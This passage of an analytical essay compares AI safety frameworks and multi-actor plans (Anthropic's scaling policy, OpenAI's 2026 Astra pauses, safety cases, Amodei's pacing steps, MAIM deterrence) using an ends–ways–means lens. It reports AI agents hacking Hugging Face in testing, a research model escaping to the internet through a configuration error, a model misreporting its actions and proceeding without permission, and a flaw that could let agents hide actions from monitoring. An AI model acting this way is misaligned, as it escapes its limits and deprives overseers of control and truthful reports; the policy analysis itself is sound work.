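|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Match them, delaying if necessary |
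| A careless competitor is level with it | Nothing in the policy requires a delay |

The last row is an inference from the other two, but it is probably the most likely case. Scholars such as Milevski complained that ends–ways–means leaves out the other side. Anthropic has made the other side central to its policy, with the awkward result that a reckless rival can release Anthropic from its duty. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

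### A broken promise or a more honest one

Many readers thought the company had gone back on its word. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound before hearing the Sirens. Another said people had chosen careers because of the promise to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote two long critiques. The first, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also included the complaint that Anthropic had abandoned earlier commitments, and the second described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

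Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of binding itself, but replies that the policy always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund found this clause in a footnote, which from the second version onwards let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They conclude that the commitments were always conditional, and that the real change is that Anthropic used to start with high standards it could lower if others fell short, whereas it now starts with lower standards and raises them if others do well or if it has a clear lead.

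The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that it had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was still below a threshold for automating research, but admitted in its log of policy updates that showing this was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway, and nothing shows that a wish to avoid a burdensome requirement affected its judgement, but an outsider could not have ruled that out.

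Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, mainly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports help to make up for what Anthropic dropped. They were also less worried than others about the lost promise, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their doubt matters strategically because a course of action that leaders do not intend to take is not one of their ways. Yet even if nobody meant to keep the promise, it gave Anthropic a reason not to release a dangerous model, since doing so would have meant breaking its word in public. Anthropic would probably face less trouble if it said in a Risk Report that the danger was high and explained why it went ahead.

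Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, reaching version 3.4 in July. In April it stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and reported that it had met two Roadmap goals. One was to launch the ambitious security projects, which would count as an activity in a logic model. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that the company would be "grading its own homework".

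### OpenAI's pauses, August to November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early in August, OpenAI's tests of Astra, a model then in development, raised a separate concern. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploiting them without human help.

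Under the framework, OpenAI then had to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing its own model over such concerns. OpenAI's later moves that year used all three usual remedies.

| Month | What OpenAI did | In Lykke's terms |
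|---|---|---|
| August | Paused some training for two weeks, and kept a large training run on hold until the 28th | Delayed the end |
| August | Strengthened the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring | Added means |
| September | Released GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking skills open at first only to a small group of testers | Phased the end |
| September | Paused training of its most capable models after a research model reached the internet | Delayed the end |
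| September | Scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, hoping to train later models from the same base | Delayed the end and changed the way |
| October | Restarted training without live internet access | Changed the way |

The labels depend on the planner's end. A pause delays a more capable model, if that is OpenAI's end, but it is one of the ways if the end is to avoid a disaster. OpenAI has both ends, and in August they conflicted. Lykke's model does not cover what to do when two ends conflict. The Preparedness Framework covered one such case by giving safety priority above a set level of hacking ability.

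More means alone would not have been enough. The way OpenAI was testing its agents harmed Hugging Face's systems, and more computing power would have produced more agents doing the same thing. The problem was closer to design risk, so the changes in method mattered most.

It is less clear how well the changes worked. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. The paper reports a test modelled on the July incident, in which an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack decoy targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. This was good evidence against a repeat of the July incident. Later in September, however, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, weeks after OpenAI had restarted its large run under new security requirements.

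GPT-6.1 Astra then failed its safety tests, including those on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was less reliable than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission. So the good behaviour OpenAI had measured in one version did not carry over to the next. No capability threshold seems to have stopped this release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal product decision, since the model would not have been good for users.

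Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Elkus recommended this kind of war game, though here the agents were themselves the possible opponent. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported three weeks later on weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked this.

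The product was delayed only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the model's predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### From lists of controls to safety cases

On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, OpenAI also argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for these documents to eventually meet the standard of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

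A list of controls tells staff what to install, while a safety case has to explain why the controls are enough. That makes it a theory of success for the narrow aim of avoiding harm. OpenAI's guidelines, as summarised by Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, also include something like Meiser's theory of failure:

- A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it.
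- Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If staff discover a flaw that undermines the argument, they pause every run that depends on it.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction in its written policy. It called its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make. But it expects the full argument only in its recommendations for the industry. Karnofsky contrasts a safety case, which is meant to show that a company has met a standard, with a Risk Report, which describes the current level of risk. An unconvincing safety case should stop the run, but Anthropic can go ahead despite an alarming Risk Report if it explains why.

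OpenAI's version is stricter but newer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It calls safety cases an aspiration because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft, and it admits that the requirements slow its releases. The reviewers with a veto are its own executives, who also want the next model. By 1 December, OpenAI was asking other developers to accept common checkpoints because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

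### The checklist charge

In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, published the essay "The Checklist". It sets out what he thought Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, would have to do for the development of superhuman AI to go well. He grouped the tasks by whether they come before, during or after the arrival of AI systems that can do the work of human researchers.

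Bowman's essay is more of a strategy than its title suggests. It puts the tasks in order, and its plan for the middle period depends on a definite way, which is to have AI systems do much of the safety research, as OpenAI had planned in 2023. But it doesn't rank its aims. Bowman wanted the company to keep up with the most capable models and also to be ready to pause, and these aims conflict if a rival catches up just as a model looks dangerous. Anthropic settled that conflict seventeen months later in version 3.0 of its policy, mostly in favour of keeping up.

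Outside graders have made the charge more bluntly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the summer 2025 edition, one reviewer wrote that none of the companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI under control. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a D for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten human survival. The panel grades safety frameworks separately, so a company can have a respectable framework and still get a D for existential safety. These grades predate Anthropic's Roadmap and OpenAI's safety cases, which might raise them a little.

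A defender of the frameworks can answer that a safety rule ought to be a checklist. A pilot who finds ice on the wings needs a rule that keeps the plane on the ground, not a theory of how the airline will prosper, and a short, specific rule is harder for an impatient manager to argue with. Lykke's critics were writing about contests, where the other side adapts, whereas a safety rule is meant to stop an action. OpenAI's slowdown in August supports this reply, because the company had written down in advance what "Critical" meant and what it would then have to do.

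A useful checklist can still distort the work. Karnofsky recalls that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard led staff to concentrate on a few measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. He worries that ordinary security suffered. Staff also disagreed about which attackers the standard covered. Gasper found similar habits among aid officials who used logframes.

The comparison with the pilot also depends on conditions that AI companies mostly lack. The pilot can see the ice, whereas Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests. A regulator grounds every airline's planes in the same weather, but no regulator can yet do that to every AI developer. The ground crew also know how to remove ice. OpenAI could similarly resume training in October because it had found specific holes in its systems and knew how to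 close them. If a company stopped because it suspected that a model was hiding its aims, its rule would have worked as soon as the company stopped, but the staff would still need a way to find out whether the suspicion was right.

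## 2024 to 2026: AI plans that depend on many actors

A company can follow its own safety framework without anyone's permission. Since 2024, researchers and executives have also published plans for making advanced AI safe for everyone. These plans need help from rival companies and governments that the planners do not control.

The most general of these plans comes from Convergence Analysis, a research group that urged people working on AI governance to state a theory of victory. The group used this military phrase for a plan made up of an endgame, in which AI's threat to human survival stays negligible, and a plausible way to get there. It described three such theories and did not choose between them. Countries could agree to a moratorium, never developing AI beyond a certain level. One well-controlled AI system, which the group called an AI leviathan, could stop anyone else from building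 a dangerous one. Or governments could pay for defensive technology and keep it ahead of the means of attack. BlueDot (2025), which runs courses on AI safety, counts the moratorium as a cooperative form of deterrence and the leviathan as a hostile one.

Two other plans are for a single careful company. One is *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, by Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. BlueDot describes it as a set of decision trees for staying competitive while advancing safety, with rules of thumb for dividing up resources. The other is the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The roadmap is for a worse case, in which the two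 governments make no such deal and a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months.

The last two plans are mostly for governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that companies slow down first and governments join them.

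None of these writers used Lykke's headings, so the sorting below is a reconstruction.

| Plan | Ends | Ways | Means | Who holds the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | Keep AI's threat to human survival negligible | A moratorium, an AI leviathan, or defences that outpace attacks | Control of computing power, a decisive lead, or research money | Governments, or whoever is ahead |
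| Clymer | Advance safety without falling behind | Decision trees for a careful company | Staff and computing power | An imagined company |
| Alignment roadmap | Avoid creating a misaligned superintelligence | Build AIs that can do safety research, pause, then hand the work to them | A lead of one to twelve months | The leading company, until a rival catches up |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Stop any state from dominating through AI, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, stay competitive | Threaten sabotage, track chips, make chips at home | Spies, hackers, chip records, factories | Several governments and the chip industry |
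| Amodei | Give safety work time to keep up | Outside evaluators, then limits among democracies, then a deal with China | Access, legal permission, ways to check compliance | Anthropic for its own evaluators, and rivals and governments for the rest |

The last column is an addition to Lykke's model, and most of the problems are in it. OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on computing power that other managers could withhold, but those managers at least worked for the same company.

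### Harms to avoid

Most of the ends in the table are harms to prevent, and knowing what to prevent gives little guidance about what to do. The town council wanted no child to drown, but it still had to choose between lessons and a fence. Convergence Analysis argued that bringing about one good outcome is easier than avoiding several bad ones separately, and that separate efforts against different dangers can undermine each other.

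This is only partly right. Containment also aimed to prevent a harm, and it guided American policy for forty years. Governments that disagree about what a good future is may still agree that they do not want to lose control of AI, so preventing a harm may be the only kind of end they can share.

Amodei's plan has a different fault, which is that he names "pacing the frontier" as his goal when pacing is a way. The end is to reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He argues that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce that risk if companies spent the time on alignment. He recalls asking, when people called for a pause in 2023, what anyone would do with the extra time, since models were then too weak to deceive or attack anybody and there was little to study. He thinks today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of evidence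 about how alignment fails.

A company that treats pacing as its end can achieve it without becoming any safer. Elon Musk, who endorsed the essay, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be a kind of pacing, but it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were in an internal test.

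More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed an open letter calling on the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good response. They are unsure how strong the case is, and they recommend steps that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. The letter's end is to have the option to slow down, so a government can start work on it alone, before any rival has agreed to anything.

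### Lead time as a resource

The roadmap's main resource is time. The leading company keeps improving its models until they could do nearly all AI and safety research themselves. It then pauses, uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy, and hands the research over to them. It keeps part of the lead in reserve because the models will need time after the handover too. A company six months ahead might pause for four months and keep two in reserve.

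A lead fits awkwardly under means because competitors control its size as much as the company does. If a competitor steals the model in the first week of the pause, the six-month lead may shrink to almost nothing, although the company still has all its staff and chips. A planner using Lykke's stool would see the means leg shorten only after the theft.

The roadmap says that even with these means, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of its plan. It also considers an option in which the company stops improving its models, lets the others overtake it, spends everything on safety research and gives the results away. It predicts that chief executives would refuse. Clymer's imagined company could not choose this option if staying competitive is one of its ends, whereas a company that wanted only to prevent a catastrophe would at least have to consider it.

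### Amodei's three steps

Each of Amodei's steps needs agreement from more people than the one before, though he says companies and governments need not take them strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | Each company | Anthropic had begun, and OpenAI had promised to follow |
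| Common safety standards and limits on speed in democratic countries | Competing companies, with their governments' permission | Amodei had outlined a law |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Above all the United States and China | The two had set up a hotline for AI incidents, but President Trump had rejected a slowdown |

Anthropic could take the first step alone and did so at once, as *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported. The evaluators check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, and without such checks nobody could trust a promise made under the other two steps. The second step faces a legal obstacle because competition rules generally forbid companies from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei probably means this when he writes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging. *Anthropic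 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as wanting companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because legislation is slow.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains why other companies would go along. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the Race to the Top, and it is a theory of success for the part of the plan that Anthropic does not control. Sam Altman's quick promise to bring evaluators into OpenAI fits this theory, but it could also be explained more simply, since OpenAI had just had a summer of incidents and needed to reassure people.

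In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence as well as running its Race to the Top, and that this draws its competitors into both races. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Whether the faster pace is worth it depends on how good the practices that competitors copy are, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's are woefully inadequate.

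The mechanism works through applicants, customers and journalists, so it has no obvious way to influence a foreign government. For China, Amodei proposes negotiating while restricting sales of advanced chips, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to exclude China from the governance of AI. He also reports that Trump dismissed a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The United States restricted the Soviet Union's purchases while bargaining with it, so combining the two is not absurd, but the restrictions do make it harder to persuade the Chinese government to accept a deal.

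Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's outline of a law includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. These waits alone would take four to six generations of models to add up to the year that he thinks could make such a difference. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. A planner using Lykke's headings would notice this gap between ends and means, and the other parts of the proposed law, such as required tests and safety thresholds, would have to fill it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to avoid the gap by banning AI too powerful for people to control. Their bill would need China's agreement even more than Amodei's plan does, unless they would accept America stopping alone.

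### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues begin by rejecting other strategies, including two that resemble Convergence Analysis's moratorium and leviathan. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They think a government project to build superintelligence first, modeled on the Manhattan Project, would be visible to satellites and easy to attack, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

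They propose deterrence instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the if-then form that Jakobsen recommends, the claim is that if a state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will disable the project, because they would be in danger whether the state succeeded or lost control of its AI, and that states that expect this will not try. The sabotage could start with spying and escalate through tampering by insiders, hidden hacking and open cyberattacks on cooling or power supplies. Missile strikes on datacentres would be among the most extreme steps, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Burying a datacentre for protection would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

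| Heading | Deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|
| Ends | No state gains a monopoly of power through AI |
| Ways | Threaten to sabotage any project that seeks one |
| Means | Spies and hackers, with missiles in reserve |

The ends, ways and means match well, since a major power already has the means and an attack costs far less than the project it would ruin. Ferris would have found no shortage in any of the three. Doubts appear only when the claim is set out step by step. The right-hand column of the table below is not from Hendrycks and colleagues.

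| Link | Why it should hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn of the project in time | Company security is weak enough that one unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone would do | AI speeds up research so much that a month's ignorance matters |
| They recognise a bid for dominance | The stakes make them watch closely | Training a model to sell looks much the same |
| Sabotage stops the project | Datacentres depend on power and cooling and cannot be hidden | The company repairs the damage and starts again |
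| The victim does not escalate | Both sides know the steps of retaliation in advance | It answers with an attack on something else |
| So no state tries | Leaders expect to lose the project | Leaders doubt the threat, or think they can finish first |

Recognizing a bid for dominance through AI is probably the weakest part of the plan. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, whereas such a bid might look like a company improving a product. Hendrycks and colleagues treat fully autonomous AI research as the dangerous step and distinguish it from research in which AI assists. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was starting to build its successors across the industry. An intelligence officer in Beijing would have had to decide whether that was assistance or the dangerous step, and the evidence could have supported either answer.

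Faster AI progress makes the decision harder. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that automated research might compress ten years of progress into one. At that rate, a rival that took a month to discover a project would have missed as much progress as now takes ten months.

Their case against a moratorium is in some tension with their case for deterrence. If neither side can see enough to trust a moratorium, it is not obvious that either can see enough to know when to attack. A partial answer is that a treaty needs evidence that both parties accept, while a government can order sabotage based on stolen information that it could never show to anyone. But that government can also be wrong, and may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

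Another problem is that hidden sabotage can delay a project without deterring anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues favor attacks that leave few traces, and they point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives the attacker cover. But a company that blames bad luck will run the training again. The paper acknowledges that deterrence requires each side to know that the other is willing to attack. A government would therefore have to advertise its willingness in general while denying each particular attack, as governments manage to do with espionage.

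MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in who moves first. Under mutual assured destruction, a country strikes back only if it is attacked, but under MAIM the deterring country must attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The threatened punishment is also much milder, since a country would lose a datacentre rather than be destroyed. Some leaders might take that risk for lasting dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to be tempted. They suggest that states could strengthen the deterrent by threatening assets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

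Events since then have given the theory little support, though they do not refute it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. But in September 2026 Amodei's two reasons for slowing down were the speed of automated research and the attack on Hugging Face, not fear of sabotage. Trump's remark about winning does not sound as if he expects to be stopped. A defender could answer that no threat has had to work because no government has yet made an open bid for superintelligence, and that leaders who are deterred would be unlikely to say so.

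Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs upkeep, and compare it to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They want governments to agree on the steps of escalation, place datacentres far from cities, allow some transparency into them, and keep large numbers of chips away from reckless regimes. In one table, they separate tame problems from wicked ones, much as Carr separates clear problems from complex ones. They regard the means, in Lykke's sense, as the easy part, because they class preparing cyberattacks on datacentres as tame, and defining the thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects as wicked.

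Much of the upkeep of MAIM needs the cooperation that *Superintelligence Strategy* argues a moratorium could not get. The paper's defenders might reply that MAIM differs because it has a threat behind it, since the paper expects states to break any treaty not backed by force. BlueDot similarly argues, in a list of strategies that help each other, that a credible threat of sabotage makes an agreement more attractive. On that reading, MAIM is better as a reason to sign a treaty than as a replacement for one.

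The plan's other parts conflict with its deterrence. To keep dangerous models from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect them much better against theft. Stronger security would also make it harder for China to monitor American projects, and the plan relies on that monitoring to keep the peace. Security good enough to stop terrorists might still not stop a foreign intelligence service, so a narrow range of security levels may serve both aims. The plan also calls for states to strengthen themselves with AI and make more chips at home, and a rival could easily see either as preparation to dominate. Lykke's model does not test for such conflicts, because it compares ways with ends and means but not with one another.

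### BlueDot's tests for a plan

BlueDot has also written a guide to judging AI safety plans, most of which it considers pretty bad. BlueDot avoids the word "strategy" because readers tend to take it to mean a set of goals, and defines a plan as a set of actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" covers both how an action helps and what would motivate somebody to take it. The American plan for Syrian rebels had no good answer to the question of motivation.

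A plan has to meet four basic criteria, with the initials SAFE. The examples in the table are not BlueDot's.

| Criterion | What it requires | A plan that struggles with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | If everyone does their part, the world is safe from misuse, authoritarian rule and loss of control | The alignment roadmap, by its writers' own account |
| Action-orientated | People can see what to do, and do not just read what will happen | *AI 2040*, which is a story about what two governments do |
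| Feasible | No important actor has to do much against its own interests | Amodei's step three, while Trump rejects a slowdown |
| Encompassing | It covers every country, from now until the danger is over | Clymer's decision trees, which cover one company |

BlueDot would also like a plan to survive the failure of some of its parts and to let people tell early whether it is working. Aid officials asked for much the same when they put indicators and assumptions into the logframe.

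Nearly all these plans face a conflict between sufficiency and feasibility. A careful company could follow the roadmap without waiting for its competitors, but doing so would probably not be enough. Plan A might be enough, but it depends on a deal between the United States and China. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this as a verified deal to slow down, be radically transparent and spread AI's benefits widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of.

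BlueDot's feasibility test may be too strict, because an actor's interests depend on what the others do. In 1970 neither superpower would have given up its missile defences alone, but in 1972 both limited them, because each gained more from the other's restraint than it lost by its own. A fairer test would be whether an action is in an actor's interest if the others act too, and whether they can check on one another. Some of the promises in Anthropic's current policy already depend on what competitors do. The fairer test would still exclude many plans, including any that rely on a government's goodwill towards a rival it cannot inspect.

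### One shared plan or many

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the field needs a single plan. Supporters of a single plan argue that every group could succeed at its own task and still leave the overall problem unsolved. For example, researchers might find a reliable way to align a superintelligence that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to apply, then discover that nobody had worked on getting every developer to use it. Even a poor plan, if published, would show this gap and help funders see where too many people were doing the same work.

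Their opponents reply that no one has the authority to draw up such a plan or assign the tasks. People also define the problem differently, and settling on one definition would make it easier to ignore dangers it leaves out. Early agreement could deprive an unusual idea of support even if it later proved right. A detailed public plan would also make it easier to find ways to evade it. On this view, most people should choose one thing they do well and say openly what they are leaving undone, so that others can do it.

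BlueDot takes a position between the two. It wants people to work on different things under a common direction. After reading more than fifty plans, it concluded that the best hope was probably for several loosely coordinated groups to pursue different strategies. It thinks this makes the field less vulnerable to wrong forecasts and uses more kinds of talent.

Supporting several plans as a hedge works only when one plan's success does not ruin another. The roadmap calls for a careful American company to build AIs that can do nearly all AI research, and then to pause. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, China should be most willing to attack the company's datacentres just before that pause. Someone who supported both plans would be paying one group to build the target and another to explain why a rival should attack it. Spotting this conflict doesn't require a shared plan, but someone has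 to be responsible for comparing the two.
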